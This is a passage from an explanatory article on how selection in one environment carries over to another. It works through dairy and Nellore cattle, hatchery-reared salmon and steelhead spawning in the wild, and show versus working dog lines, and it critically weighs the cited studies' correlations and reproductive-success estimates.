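| Second | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| Third | 0.83 | 0.48 |

Cows with the same total yield can have steep or flat lactation curves, so a study of totals can miss the reranking in persistency. Van Niekerk and colleagues suggest that this is why several earlier comparisons, including those by Neser and by Kearney, found so little interaction.

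The persistency estimates are less settled than they look in the table. An earlier version of the analysis, in van Niekerk's *Genomic evaluation in different environments in the South African Holstein breed* (2024), gave correlations of 0.22 to 0.27 for the first lactation and 0.55 to 0.68 for later ones, across milk, fat and protein. The published range for the same traits is 0.40 to 0.60. In both versions, the correlations for persistency are well below those for level of yield, but only the earlier version shows a clear difference between first and later lactations.

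The same study also supports the idea that the American rank changes were partly due to chance. Van Niekerk and colleagues analysed both systems together, so a bull's daughters on pasture also informed his rating on mixed rations. The rank correlations between their ratings in the two systems were mostly above 0.92 for level of yield. Kearney rated bulls separately in each system, and the rank correlation for milk was only 0.59, although the genetic correlations in the two studies were similar.

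### Why some traits change more than others

A cow's late-lactation milk depends on what she can eat and how she uses her body reserves. On mixed rations, farmers often feed cows according to their yield, at least in the first months, and the cows still have feed in the dry season. Cows on pasture have to produce milk through about two and a half seasons as the grass changes. Van Niekerk and colleagues argue that differences in how cows store and use energy therefore affect milk production differently in the two systems. In their data, the genetic variance in milk at the end of the first lactation was 42% higher on mixed rations than on pasture. Their argument could plausibly explain the low correlation for persistency, but they did not measure the cows' reserves.

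Feeding by yield would also explain why heritability was higher on pasture. If the best milkers get the most feed, the records can't fully separate the effect of a cow's genes from the effect of her ration. On pasture, cows have more equal access to the same grass.

Comparisons between countries give a similar ordering of traits. *A common reference population from four European Holstein populations increases reliability* reports correlations between countries that averaged 0.98 for udder depth, 0.88 for protein yield and 0.70 for fertility. Udder depth is anatomical, while fertility depends on nearly everything that happens to a cow, including how her farmer decides when to breed her. Countries may also record fertility differently, which would lower its correlation even if the bulls' true ranking were the same in each.

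Fertility rankings do not always change between environments. In the US herds, SARE reports correlations of 1 between grazing and confinement for the time from calving to first insemination and for the number of inseminations per pregnancy. In Canada the correlation for the interval between calvings was 0.64, but there were too few data to distinguish it from 1. *From Genome to Phenome*, a review of organic and conventional dairying, cites Danish results that range from 0.61 for one measure of fertility in heifers to 1.00 for the same measure in cows. When a trait's heritability is only a few percent, it takes an enormous amount of data to show that a correlation of 0.6 is really below 1.

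The best bull can also change when bulls rank the same on each trait, because farmers value the traits differently. Suppose one bull's daughters give 200 kg more milk a year than another's but conceive five days later. If milk earns 10 cents a kilogram after feed costs and each day of delay costs $2 in a barn, the first bull is worth $10 a year more per daughter. In a seasonal pasture herd where each day of delay costs $6, he is worth $10 less. According to SARE, such differences in emphasis may be large. Farmers can account for them by weighting existing ratings differently, which is much cheaper than a second testing programme.

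### Different strains on the same grass

The correlations so far compare bulls within one population. They don't show whether the population as a whole suits pasture, because the bulls' daughters could rank in the same order there and still all be too thin or too infertile to stay in the herd. To find out, researchers need to compare cows of different origins on the same pasture.

New Zealand has long bred its Holstein-Friesians on pasture. SARE describes a trial there by Kolver and colleagues (2000), who compared local heifers with heifers of overseas, mainly North American, descent. Fed only pasture, the overseas heifers could not maintain acceptable body weight and condition (fat and muscle reserves, which a trained observer scores by eye and hand).

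SARE also describes an Australian trial in which Fulkerson (1997) fed a high-yielding line and an average line on pasture alone, pasture with a little stored feed, and pasture with a lot of it. The high line gave more milk on all three diets, but its lead shrank as the stored feed decreased, and its cows tended to lose more weight on the pasture-based diet. For milk this was a scale effect without reranking, so a farmer choosing on milk yield alone would still have chosen the high line.

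The lost weight matters because cows living partly off their reserves tend to come into heat later. After calving, a high-yielding cow can't eat enough to cover the energy in her milk, and even the best pasture may hold too little energy per mouthful to close the gap. In Ireland, Snijders and colleagues (2001) found that cows of high genetic merit for milk were thinner at calving than cows of medium merit and lost more condition before their first insemination, although they ate more. A second Irish trial, by Dillon and colleagues (1998), found no significant interaction between genetic merit and feeding, but its diets differed much less than the Australian ones.

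On a seasonal farm this can decide whether a cow stays in the herd. Pregnancy lasts about 280 days, so to calve at the same time every year, a cow has to conceive within about 85 days of calving. SARE reports that cows in the US grazing herds took an average of 154 days, which would make seasonal calving very difficult. Grazing itself may not be the cause, since the confined cows took 148 days and more of the grazing herds were in the hot South. But the delay is a reason a grazier might reasonably want a different kind of Holstein, even though the ranking of American bulls hardly changes on grass.

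### Hot and low-input countries

Contrasts between countries are often larger than those within a single country. Hammami and colleagues compared Holsteins in Luxembourg, where farms use high feed inputs, with Holsteins in Tunisia, where inputs are low to medium. Van Niekerk and colleagues cite the study's genetic correlations between the two countries as 0.60 for milk yield and 0.36 for persistency.

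How much a Tunisian breeder loses by relying on Luxembourg ratings also depends on heritability, which Hammami estimated at 0.42 in Luxembourg and 0.19 in Tunisia. If breeders selected cows on each cow's own records, the more accurate Luxembourg records would make up for most of the reranking, and selection there would achieve 89% of the gain from selecting directly in Tunisia. For bulls with 50 daughters in each country, the share drops to 66% because ratings based on that many daughters are fairly accurate in both. The 89% also depends heavily on the Tunisian heritability estimate. *Assessment of Genetic and Health Management of Tunisian Holstein Dairy Herds* lists heritabilities for milk per lactation between 0.12 and 0.27, and at 0.27 the share would be 75%.

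Correlations for milk yield between other pairs of countries vary widely. The studies below, as cited by SARE and by Van Niekerk and colleagues, date from different decades and used different methods.

| Countries | Genetic correlation for milk yield | Cited by |
|---|---|---|
| United States and Canada | 0.96 | SARE |
| United States and Australia | 0.81 | SARE |
| United States and Colombia | 0.78 | SARE |
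| United States and New Zealand | 0.76 | SARE |
| New Zealand and Canada | 0.72 | Van Niekerk and colleagues |
| New Zealand and Italy | 0.66 | Van Niekerk and colleagues |
| United States and Mexico | 0.63 and 0.90 (two studies) | SARE |

As expected, the correlations are lowest where the systems differ most, but the two Mexican estimates are a reason not to rely much on any single number. Heat, feed, management and recording methods all differ between countries, so these figures can't separate the effect of a tropical climate from those of the other differences. Within France, by contrast, *Modelling and estimation of genotype by environment interactions for production traits* found correlations very close to 1 except between some extreme environments.

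A barn rating usually predicts milk yield well on pasture in the same country and less well abroad, particularly where farms are hot or short of feed. None of these correlations for total yield is negative or near zero, so selection in barns should still have raised milk yield in these other environments, though by less than selection within them could have. For yields on particular days of lactation, however, Van Niekerk and colleagues cite one study with correlations as low as 0.04 between herds at different levels of production. The conclusion about total milk yield does not extend to persistency, condition or fertility, so a breeder has to check each of these traits separately.

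### Nellore cattle that had both pasture and feedlot

Brazilian beef farmers face the same problem with the Nellore, a humped zebu breed that copes well with heat. Zebu cattle in the tropics usually spend more than 80% of their lives on pasture. Farmers then move some of them to a feedlot, a yard where they eat rich feed for three or four months before slaughter.

*Genotype-by-environment interaction for yearling weight of Nellore cattle in pasture and feedlot* (Santana, Bignardi and colleagues, 2025) uses the weights of 5,070 males born between 1981 and 2022 in one experimental herd in São Paulo state. Every animal lived on pasture until weaning at about seven months and then spent 168 days in a feedlot, where staff weighed it at about 378 days of age. The study compares calves that had better or worse pasture before weaning and better or worse feedlot conditions afterwards. It does not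 compare cattle kept on pasture with cattle kept in feedlots, because no group stayed on pasture throughout.

The researchers judged the quality of each pasture season by that season's calf weights at weaning, and the quality of each feedlot period by the animals' weights at the end. They then gave each animal's breeding value two slopes, one for pasture and one for feedlot, which extends the straight-line reaction norm to two environments at once.

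Santana and colleagues describe the genetic correlations between conditions as mostly above 0.80, although the mean over all combinations was 0.79. The correlation was close to 0.90 between average pasture and average feedlot conditions. It fell to around 0.60 between some of the more dissimilar conditions, such as good pasture and a poor feedlot, and the ranking of bulls visibly changed between them. Heritability ranged from 0.33 after middling pasture to 0.62 after very poor pasture, so the response to selection would also depend on the season.

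Since 1980 the herd's breeders have chosen the males in two lines that were heaviest at the end of the feedlot period, and have kept a third line at average weight as a control. Over the last 30 years of births, breeding values for weight in average conditions rose strongly in the two selected lines. Their slope for feedlot conditions also rose and their slope for pasture fell, while the control line stayed roughly level in all three. The Jinks-Connolly rule would predict the rise in the feedlot slope, because selection and better feed both increase weight there.

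Santana and colleagues' estimates suggest that cattle selected in average conditions would still outperform unselected cattle on good pasture, but by much less than elsewhere. For each kilogram that this selection adds to an animal's breeding value, the variances and covariances in the study imply that the slope for pasture falls by about 0.2 kg. The expected gain is then about 1.4 kg after the worst pasture seasons and 0.6 kg after the best. Santana and colleagues put the result more strongly, describing it as better performance in good feedlots at the expense of performance on the best pasture.

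Even that pattern has another possible explanation. Calves held back by a poor pasture season often grow unusually fast once they get rich feed, which farmers call compensatory growth. Calves from poor pasture and a good feedlot did end up heavier than calves from good pasture and a poor feedlot. If some families catch up better than others, this could appear in the model as a genetic response to pasture. Santana and colleagues accept that they can't rule out such bias. The data also all come from a single farm, though they span four decades of varied weather.

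Studies that tested different animals in the two places address the breeder's question more directly, but their results differ. Santana and colleagues cite work by Raidan and colleagues (2015), who tested young Nellore bulls either on pasture or in feedlots and found correlations of 0.75 for final weight and 0.49 for daily gain. Johnston and colleagues (2003) found correlations of 0.85 to 0.99 for body weight in temperate and tropical breeds that finished on pasture or in feedlots. The answer matters beyond the experimental herd because the herd supplies breeding stock to farms throughout Brazil, especially those that rely on pasture. Raidan and colleagues also found that breeders who tested bulls on pasture could improve feedlot performance about as much as those who tested them in feedlots, provided they selected more intensely.

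## Hatchery salmon and trout released into the wild

Salmon and trout released from a hatchery have to find food, escape predators, survive at sea and compete for mates on their own. Hatcheries release more than 5 billion young salmon into the North Pacific each year (Christie, Ford and Blouin, 2014, *On the reproductive success of early-generation hatchery fish in the wild*). Many are released only for people to catch. Others are meant to spawn in the river and rebuild a declining wild population, a practice managers call supplementation. In supplementation, the hatchery is the selection environment, the river is the target environment, and the most important trait is how many surviving offspring a fish leaves.

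### The hatchery cycle

The cycle starts when staff trap adult fish returning from the sea to spawn. These adults, called the broodstock, may be wild or hatchery-raised. Staff mix eggs and sperm by hand, usually from one female and one male. Males in a river compete for females and many leave no offspring, but in a hatchery a weak competitor can breed as well as a strong one. This is called relaxed selection, the weakening of selection on a trait that no longer affects which animals breed.

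The young fish then grow up in crowded tanks with plenty of rich feed and no predators. Most programmes keep them for up to a year and release them as smolts, once they are ready for the sea. Wild steelhead, rainbow trout that migrate to the sea, typically take two years to reach that stage, so hatchery steelhead have to grow unusually fast. Blouin, Wrey and colleagues (2021) point out in *Offspring of first-generation hatchery steelhead trout (Oncorhynchus mykiss) grow faster* that larger smolts are also more likely to survive at sea. A trait that helps a fish grow quickly on pellets in a crowded tank therefore helps it return and breed, even if that trait would endanger its offspring in a stream with predators and little food.

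The survivors return after a year or more at sea. Some spawn in the river alongside wild fish. Their offspring live from the time they hatch in the natural conditions that their parents avoided by spending their first year in a hatchery.

Biologists use the term adaptation to captivity for genetic changes, caused by these pressures, that make a population do better in captivity. *Loss of plasticity in maturation timing after ten years of captive spawning*, on a hatchery for the endangered delta smelt, notes that such adaptation can occur together with relaxed selection. Relaxed selection alone is not expected to make fish better at living in a hatchery, so researchers can look for adaptation by testing whether the fish have become better at it.

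### Counting offspring with DNA

Researchers use DNA to identify a salmon's offspring. They trap adults at a dam or weir, clip a small piece of fin from each, record whether it came from a hatchery, and let it continue upstream. Later they sample the next generation, either as young fish or as returning adults, and look for the pair of adults whose genotypes could have produced each one. Relative reproductive success (RRS) is the average number of surviving offspring per hatchery fish divided by the average per wild fish when both spawn in the wild. An RRS of 0.9 means that hatchery fish leave 10% fewer surviving offspring on average than wild fish.

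Matching offspring to parents can produce false matches. In *Broodstock History Strongly Influences Natural Spawning Success in Hatchery Steelhead (Oncorhynchus mykiss)*, Ford, Murdoch and colleagues (2016) tested for these by comparing adults from one year with adults that had spawned only the year before and so could not have been their parents. Between 23% and 43% of the fish matched a single "parent", but at most 4.4% matched a pair. The researchers therefore based their results on offspring with two matched parents.

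Chance is a larger problem, because a few fish produce most of the next generation and most leave no offspring. In simulations by Christie and colleagues with a true relative reproductive success (RRS) of 0.8 and only 50 returning fish, 95% of the estimates fell between 0.5 and 1.3. Even samples of more than 400 fish gave little chance of detecting a true 10% loss in reproductive success. A study that finds no significant difference is therefore weak evidence that hatchery fish reproduce as well as wild ones.

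The same review combined 51 RRS estimates from six studies of four species, all from programmes that used local broodstock. The hatchery fish reproduced less successfully than the wild fish in 46 of the 51 estimates, and the average was about 0.53.

| River | Species | Wild fish among the broodstock | Average RRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hood River, Oregon | Steelhead | 100% | 0.74 |
| Umpqua River, Oregon | Coho salmon | 50% | 0.64 |
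| Johnson Creek, Idaho | Chinook salmon | 98% | 0.63 |
| Malbaie River, Quebec | Atlantic salmon | nearly all | 0.49 |
| Wenatchee River, Washington | Chinook salmon | 30% | 0.45 |
| Little Sheep Creek, Oregon | Steelhead | 10% | 0.38 |

The two programmes with the fewest wild broodstock had the lowest averages, but the Malbaie fish did only slightly better with almost entirely wild parents. The rivers also differ in species and rearing methods, so this comparison can't show how much the broodstock matters. The Hood River figure could be as high as 0.85, depending on how the calculation accounts for fish that anglers caught in the first years. Relative to wild fish of the same sex, hatchery males usually did worse than hatchery females.

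### Inherited effects and effects of rearing

Hatchery fish can have a low RRS even if the hatchery hasn't changed them genetically. Hatchery Chinook in the Wenatchee tended to spawn further downstream, probably because of where staff had released them, and fish that spawned there left fewer offspring. Hatchery males also tended to return younger, which put them at a disadvantage. The offspring of hatchery fish wouldn't necessarily inherit either disadvantage.

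To separate the two effects, researchers use a common-garden design, raising the offspring of different parents under the same conditions. If the groups still differ, the cause must be something the parents passed on.

The best-known example is the work on steelhead in the Hood River, where a dam blocked the way upstream and staff handled every fish that passed. For five years the hatchery crossed some wild fish with each other and some with first-generation hatchery fish, and raised all the offspring together. According to the review by Christie and colleagues, Araki, Cooper and Blouin reported in 2007 that fish with one hatchery parent left 55 to 60% as many offspring when they spawned in the wild as fish with two wild parents did, a reduction caused by the extra generation of captivity on one side of the family.

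That loss is surprisingly large. Hatchery fish with two wild parents did only 15 to 26% worse than wild fish, even though that gap includes both selection in their own generation and any effect of growing up in tanks. The harm may accelerate from one generation to the next, or chance may have exaggerated the difference.

Araki, Cooper and Blouin (2009), in *Carry-over effect of captive breeding reduces reproductive fitness of wild-born descendants*, then followed fish that had hatched in the river. Those with two hatchery parents had 37% of the reproductive success of those with two wild parents. If the figure is right, the harm spreads into the wild population. However, *A single generation in the wild increases fitness* (2024) cites a re-analysis by Kitada and colleagues, who allowed for variance and bias in the estimates and could not rule out that the two groups reproduced equally well.

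### Better in the hatchery, worse in the river

In 2012, Christie and three colleagues compared how the Hood River fish performed in the hatchery. According to Ahearn's *Hatchery Fish Adapting To Captivity Within One Generation* (2011), the study drew on genetic analysis of 12,700 fish. First-generation hatchery fish used as broodstock produced almost twice as many returning offspring as wild broodstock did. Relaxed selection alone would not explain that advantage.

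Among the wild broodstock, the fish that did best in the hatchery had offspring that did worst in the river. *Genetic adaptation to novel environments can occur on ecological timescales*, a conference abstract by Christie, reports that hatchery fish with fewer than five siblings averaged 2.05 returning offspring in the wild, and that fish from larger families averaged fewer.

By the formula for indirect selection, this pattern implies a negative genetic correlation between success in the hatchery and success in the river, unlike the positive correlations for total milk yield in cattle. Selection in the hatchery seems to have left the Hood River fish worse at reproducing in the wild than they would have been with no selection.

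Blouin and colleagues looked for the mechanism in another Oregon population, from the Wilson River. They bred 20 families from pairs of wild steelhead and 20 from pairs of first-generation hatchery steelhead. In May they put some young from nearly every family into hatchery tanks and others into two artificial streams with natural insect food. Kingfishers hunted in the streams, but the water held no large predators.

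In the tanks, the offspring of hatchery fish averaged 127.6 mm by November on ordinary feed, compared with 123.6 mm for the offspring of wild fish. In the streams, between 5 and 36 of the 120 young from each family survived until late October, and survival was higher in the wild families (p = 0.025). Both results fit the idea that hatcheries select for traits that speed growth in tanks but reduce survival in streams. They also suggest that hatchery fish leave few descendants partly because their young die, not only because the adults compete badly for mates.

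The experiment gave less support to a further prediction. If the same genes speed up growth in tanks and lower survival in streams, the fastest-growing families of each type should survive worst. The trend was in that direction but was not statistically significant, and 38 families is a small sample for such a test. The researchers had also lost the records of which stream each survivor came from and how large it was, so they couldn't compare growth in the streams.

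Another weakness of the common garden is that the hatchery mothers had spent their first year in tanks, which might have affected their eggs without any genetic change. Christie, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Heritable Genetic Effects Caused by a Single Generation of Captive Breeding*, using steelhead from a third Oregon river, the Siletz. They crossed hatchery and wild parents in all four combinations, raised the offspring together, and measured gene activity in 120 of them. They found that 385 genes differed in activity between offspring of two hatchery parents and offspring of two wild parents, but only five differed between offspring of a hatchery mother and wild father and offspring of a wild mother and hatchery father.

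Gene activity in those mixed families lay midway between the two pure groups, as expected if each parent contributed half of the effect. If the mothers' upbringing were the cause, the mixed families should have differed about as much as the pure ones. When the researchers shuffled the hatchery and wild labels at random, differences as large as the observed ones appeared in about 2% of trials. The experiment can't distinguish changes in the genes from chemical marks on the DNA that both parents might pass on, and it didn't test whether any of the 385 genes affects survival.

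### Programmes with better results

The Nez Perce Tribe began a supplementation programme for Chinook in Johnson Creek, Idaho, in 1998, using almost only wild broodstock in a stream with little previous hatchery influence. *Supportive breeding boosts natural population abundance with minimal negative impacts on fitness* (Hess, Rabe and colleagues, 2012) followed the programme for two generations. Fish taken into the hatchery produced on average 4.7 times as many returning adults as fish left to spawn in the creek, even counting those that died before spawning. They also produced 1.3 times as many adult grandchildren, although their hatchery-reared offspring had to breed in the wild.

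The count of grandchildren covers only the first two years of broodstock, so the advantage of 1.3 among grandchildren should be compared with the average of 2.0 among offspring in those years, not with 4.7. From offspring to grandchildren, the advantage fell from 2.8 to 1.4 for one year's broodstock and stayed at about 1.2 or 1.3 for the other.

Hess and colleagues found no significant harm to wild fish that mated with hatchery fish. Mixed pairs left 107% as many returning offspring as wild pairs, and pairs of hatchery fish left 94%. But a DNA test can identify a pair only if it left at least one offspring, so these figures omit pairs that left none. When the researchers counted all the adults individually, hatchery females did as well as wild ones, with a relative reproductive success (RRS) of 1.00. The RRS of hatchery males was 0.64, and for males that returned at three years old it was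 0.32.

Hess and colleagues correctly argue that fish without offspring can't pass harmful genes to the wild population, but this doesn't show that the successful hatchery fish carry none. The samples were also small, with only four identified offspring from pairs of hatchery fish in 2003. The study is good evidence that the programme increased the number of fish and did no large genetic harm within two generations. Smaller harm, which could accumulate over many generations, might have gone unnoticed.

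Studies of Umpqua coho and Wenatchee Chinook also did not repeat the Hood River result. Hatchery fish with hatchery parents did not do significantly worse in the wild than those with wild parents. In Wenatchee steelhead, however, Ford and colleagues found that the broodstock had a very large effect. The table shows the range of yearly RRS estimates from 2008 to 2011, based on counts of juvenile offspring.

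| Parents of the hatchery fish | Females | Males |
|---|---|---|
| Two wild fish | 0.80–1.70 | 0.26–0.93 |
| One wild and one hatchery fish | 0.46–0.54 | 0.24–0.41 |
| Two hatchery fish | 0.09–0.17 | 0.12–0.17 |

Hatchery-reared females with two wild parents did about as well as wild females, so rearing in a hatchery doesn't inevitably reduce a fish's success. The steep drop with each hatchery parent suggests an inherited effect, but this was not a clean common garden experiment, because staff raised and released the groups in partly different places. The hatchery parents may also have descended partly from an older stock with origins outside the Wenatchee, so some of the loss may have built up over decades rather than in one generation.

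Ford and colleagues find it somewhat encouraging that the fish with two hatchery parents bred so poorly. Few of their genes can have entered the wild population, which may be why the wild steelhead remained fit after decades of releases.

### Pink salmon in Alaska and other recent studies

The world's largest pink salmon hatchery programme, in Prince William Sound, Alaska, releases 600 to 700 million young fish a year, according to *Phenotypic Sorting of Pink Salmon Hatchery Strays May Alleviate Adverse Impacts* (2025). The fish spend only about a month in net pens before release. Managers don't intend them to breed in the wild, but some stray into streams and spawn there. In *Reduced relative fitness in hatchery‐origin Pink Salmon in two streams*, Shedd, Lescak and colleagues (2022) found that the strays had lower reproductive success than wild fish.

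This result may reflect the hatcheries' use of separate broodstocks for more than 15 generations, which gives differences time to build up. Staff also favoured fish that returned late in the season, because their eggs suited the temperature of the hatchery's water. A long stay in tanks can't explain the result, and development has hardly altered the streams. *Salmon hatchery strays can demographically boost wild populations* (2024) used a genetic model and predicted that strays can increase the number of fish in a wild population but reduce its diversity. The 2025 study's findings are more encouraging. They suggest that strays sort themselves by their traits in a way that may limit the harm.

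Some of the damage may also be reversible. *A single generation in the wild increases fitness* reports that wild-born descendants of hatchery Chinook had higher fitness than hatchery fish. These descendants had avoided the effects of hatchery rearing and survived selection in the river, so the improvement may not be entirely genetic.

Populations also differ in how they respond to captivity. In *Population correlates of rapid captive‐induced maladaptation in a wild fish* (2018), nine populations of brook trout spent one generation under the same captive conditions. Lifetime success in captivity, measured by combining survival at different stages, ranged from 0 to 0.35 across the populations. A result from the Hood River may therefore not hold in another river, even for the same species.

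### What managers changed

Many programmes have replaced old hatchery stocks with local wild broodstock. The Wenatchee steelhead results support this change, and *Multidisciplinary Evaluation of a 10‐Year Restoration Program for Two Endangered Atlantic Salmon* (2026) recommends both using local wild broodstock and keeping fish in captivity for as few generations as possible. The change is only a partial remedy, though, because hatchery fish in the Malbaie and Hood rivers still did worse than wild fish on average.

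Another option is to release the fish earlier. *Reduced fitness of Atlantic salmon released in the wild after one generation* (Milot, Perrier and colleagues, 2012) reports an RRS of 0.71 for salmon released in the Malbaie as fry, four months after hatching, and 0.42 for those released as smolts, at fifteen months. However, only about 49 of every 100,000 fry returned as adults, compared with 78 of every 100,000 smolts, based on the numbers released between 1998 and 2002 and the adults identified from 2002 to 2004. Multiplying each return rate by the corresponding RRS gives fry and smolts almost the same contribution to the next generation per fish released. This rough comparison probably understates the value of fry, because the researchers couldn't identify all the adults that had been released as fry.

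Changing the feed has been less successful. Blouin and colleagues cut its fat content from 18–20% to about 12%, hoping to reduce the differences in growth that selection acts on. The families still differed in size by about as much as before, and the offspring of hatchery fish still outgrew those of wild fish. *Grading by size to reduce the opportunity for domestication selection* (2025) examines sorting the fish by size during rearing, with the same aim.

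Managers could also have each family contribute equally to the next generation. *Modeling problems in conservation genetics*, a study of captive fruit flies, predicts that this would roughly halve the rate of adaptation to captivity. About half of the additive genetic variance lies between families of full siblings, and equal contributions prevent selection from acting on that half. Salmon hatcheries can only partly equalize contributions, because they can release equal numbers of fish from each family but can't control how many return from the sea.

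These changes are less certain to help wild populations recover than to improve the hatchery fish. Supplementation can greatly increase numbers. In Auke Lake, Alaska, hatchery female sockeye salmon produced about 50 times as many returning offspring as wild females in 2012, partly because the wild females failed to replace themselves that year, according to *Hatchery supplementation provides a demographic boost but alters age composition* (2024). Ford and colleagues note that some studies elsewhere have found larger natural populations after supplementation, while others have found small, inconsistent or no effects.

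## Dogs bred for shows and dogs bred for work

Many working dog breeds have split into two types, because some breeders choose parents that hunt, herd or guard well, while others choose parents that win at dog shows, where judges compare each dog's appearance with a written breed standard. Marinescu, Svartberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Genetic Architecture of Behavior in the German Shepherd Dog*, note that the split in that breed was already apparent in 1909. People who value the traditional working behaviour often worry that show lines are losing it.

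### How selection for looks can change behaviour

A breeder who wants good gundogs but picks the parents by their show results is selecting on a substitute for working ability. If looks and working ability have no genetic connection, the chosen parents will be about average at work. The selection differential for working ability is then zero, and by the breeder's equation so is the expected response. Working ability stops improving, but it shouldn't decline either. *Holding back the genes*, a review of research on the genetics of dog behaviour, likewise argues that relaxed selection alone should not remove a breed's typical behaviour. That loss would require natural selection against the behaviour, selection on another trait that also reduces it, or chance.

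Choosing dogs for their looks can worsen their behaviour if the two are genetically correlated. Suppose appearance has a heritability of 0.49, boldness has a heritability of 0.25, and the genetic correlation between them is −0.2. With a selection intensity of 1, the formula for indirect selection gives a drop in boldness of 0.07 standard deviations per generation, or 0.7 over ten generations if the correlation stays the same, which it may not. Hansen Wheat and colleagues found that behaviours which go together in ancient breeds are less closely linked in modern ones, and they attribute this to a recent shift in selection.

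Chance can shift a line's average traits in two ways. The few dogs that found a line may happen to be unusually bold or shy, which is called a founder effect. After that, each generation inherits a random sample of its parents' genes, so the average changes at random. This process, called drift, is stronger in small populations. In a line that breeds as if it had only 50 unrelated parents per generation, ten generations of drift would typically move the average of a trait with a heritability of 0.25 up or down by about 0.2 standard deviations. Two such lines would typically end up about 0.3 standard deviations apart without any selection.

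None of this is genotype-by-environment interaction in the strict sense, because show breeders select for traits other than herding. A show-bred dog that herds badly may herd badly everywhere, and moving the show to a sheep farm would not help unless the judges also scored herding. With barn-tested bulls, the breeder selects for milk, the same trait the grazier who buys the semen wants, but does so in different surroundings.

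Shows may also select for particular behaviours. Fadel, Driscoll and colleagues (2016), in *Differences in Trait Impulsivity Indicate Diversification of Dog Breeds*, point out that a show dog has to let strangers handle it, ignore other dogs and stand still for long periods. Selection on behaviour in show lines may therefore have changed direction as well as weakened.

### Comparing breeds by their current use

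Svartberg, in *Breed-typical behaviour in dogs* (2006), asked whether breeds' behaviour still reflects their original work. He used the Dog Mentality Assessment, a standard Swedish test in which a trained observer scores each dog's reactions to ten situations, such as a greeting from a stranger, a game of tug-of-war and a sudden loud noise. The sample was 13,097 dogs from 31 breeds, according to the National Canine Research Council's critical summary of the study. Herding dogs, working dogs, terriers and gundogs did not differ significantly in playfulness, curiosity, sociability or aggressiveness. A breed's behaviour was more closely related to its current use. For instance, breeds popular as pets were more playful, whatever their original purpose.

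The effective sample for this question is 31 breeds, not 13,097 dogs, and the direction of cause is uncertain. Breeders may have made popular breeds more playful, or families may have picked breeds that were already playful. The Council adds that the four traits may have little to do with the behaviour breeders originally wanted, much of which derives from how predators stalk, chase and grab prey. It also objects that Svartberg's earlier work had failed to validate the test's measure of aggressiveness.

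*Highly Heritable and Functionally Relevant Breed Differences in Dog Behaviour* (2019) combines behavioural data on more than 14,000 dogs from 101 breeds with typical DNA profiles for each breed. It finds that behavioural differences between breeds are strongly heritable and related to the breeds' functions. The high heritability doesn't contradict Svartberg's result, since recent selection also changes genes. The link with function is harder to reconcile with his result, though the two studies measured different traits.

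Neither comparison can reveal how show and working lines differ within a breed. *Breed, Behavior, and Mutt Genomics* raises this problem about another study, in which breed explained only 9% of the variation in behaviour on average. A Labrador in that study could have come from a field, show, pet or assistance line, so some of the variation within breeds may be variation between lines.

### The same split in two retriever breeds

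Golden and Labrador retrievers have each split into a field type, which breeders select for hunting, and a common type, which includes pets and show dogs. *Similar recent selection criteria associated with different behavioural effects* (2016) compares the types on a standard behaviour test, using 902 goldens (698 common and 204 field) and 1,672 Labradors (1,023 common and 649 field). The researchers expected the field type to differ from the common type in the same way in both breeds.

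For most of the six behaviours measured, the difference between field and common dogs was not the same in goldens as in Labradors. Field goldens were more curious than common goldens, but field Labradors were less curious than common Labradors. The published test statistics imply a gap of roughly 0.6 standard deviations in goldens and 0.2 in Labradors. A breeder who knew only the result for goldens would have predicted the wrong direction for Labradors.

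Training alone doesn't easily explain this. If hunters' training makes dogs more curious, field dogs of both breeds should score higher, unless owners of field goldens differ from owners of field Labradors in some relevant way, which is possible but less obvious. The researchers conclude that the genetic architecture of behaviour differs between the breeds. In terms of the formula, the genetic correlation between curiosity and whatever breeders selected for might be positive in one breed and negative in the other.

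That conclusion is stronger than it needs to be to explain the data. Drift in small lines could easily produce a gap of 0.2, so it may explain the Labrador result without selection, but the gap in goldens is about twice the typical figure for drift. Selection may also have been less similar than the title implies. Heritabilities differed between the types within each breed, which the researchers take as a sign of different selection pressures. The study had no unselected control line like the one in the Nellore herd, so it is impossible to tell whether the field dogs, the common dogs, or both changed.

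### What owners report

Lofgren, Wiener and colleagues (2014), in *Management and personality in Labrador Retriever dogs*, used owners' reports instead of a standard test. The UK Kennel Club wrote to the owners of 12,408 Labradors, and the analysis included 1,978 of the dogs. Their owners answered about 100 questions on everyday behaviour, which the researchers condensed into 12 traits.

A dog's role as gundog, show dog or pet was related to 10 of the 12 traits, more than any other factor. The largest gap between roles averaged 0.33 over those traits, compared with 0.19 for coat colour and 0.17 for exercise. Gundogs scored highest for fetching and trainability. Show dogs scored lowest for trainability, but they were less afraid of people and objects than either gundogs or pets.

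These roles describe what a dog does, not how its ancestors were bred, so a pet may come from either line. Lofgren and colleagues also describe a "category shift", in which a dog that behaves badly at shows or on shoots becomes a pet. This would make show dogs and gundogs look better behaved than pets even if all three groups had started with the same genes. Gundogs also receive intensive training, often from experienced handlers, and show dogs get used to crowds. The analysis adjusted for housing and exercise but not for training. Dogs housed outdoors were less excitable and less fearful of people and objects.

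Fadel and colleagues asked owners whether their dog came from a show or working line, which is closer to the genetic question. They measured impulsivity in 716 Border collies and 445 Labradors, all pure-bred according to their owners, with an 18-item questionnaire. Earlier work had found that its scores matched dogs' behaviour in a delayed-reward test. Overall impulsivity was higher in working collies than in working Labradors (p = 0.02), but did not differ significantly between show dogs of the two breeds. In both breeds, working dogs scored higher than show dogs for responsiveness, which covers interest in their surroundings and ease of training.

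Fadel and colleagues infer that show breeding has made the two breeds more alike, but the evidence is weak. Only 193 of the dogs came from show lines, compared with 656 from working lines, so a real difference between the show lines was more likely to go undetected. If show lines had converged, the gap between breeds should depend on the line, but the researchers found no significant interaction between breed and line. Although all the effects were small, show collies still scored higher than show Labradors (p < 0.001) for aggression and negative reactions to novelty, the factor that most clearly separated the breeds.

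Questionnaire scores can also reflect differences between the owners rather than the dogs. Someone who shoots every week may expect more obedience than someone who walks a dog in the park, and rate the same dog lower. Fadel and colleagues recruited owners through Facebook groups and forums for Labradors, collies, shows and gundog work, and members of these groups may hold firm views about their own line.

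### German shepherds sorted by DNA

Marinescu and colleagues avoided some of these problems. They used the same standard test as Svartberg and sorted 373 Swedish German shepherds by DNA instead of by the owner's description. The dogs fell into two clusters, which the researchers identified as a working type (222 dogs) and a show type (132) from the titles that the dogs and their parents had won. The other 19 dogs were too close to the border to classify.

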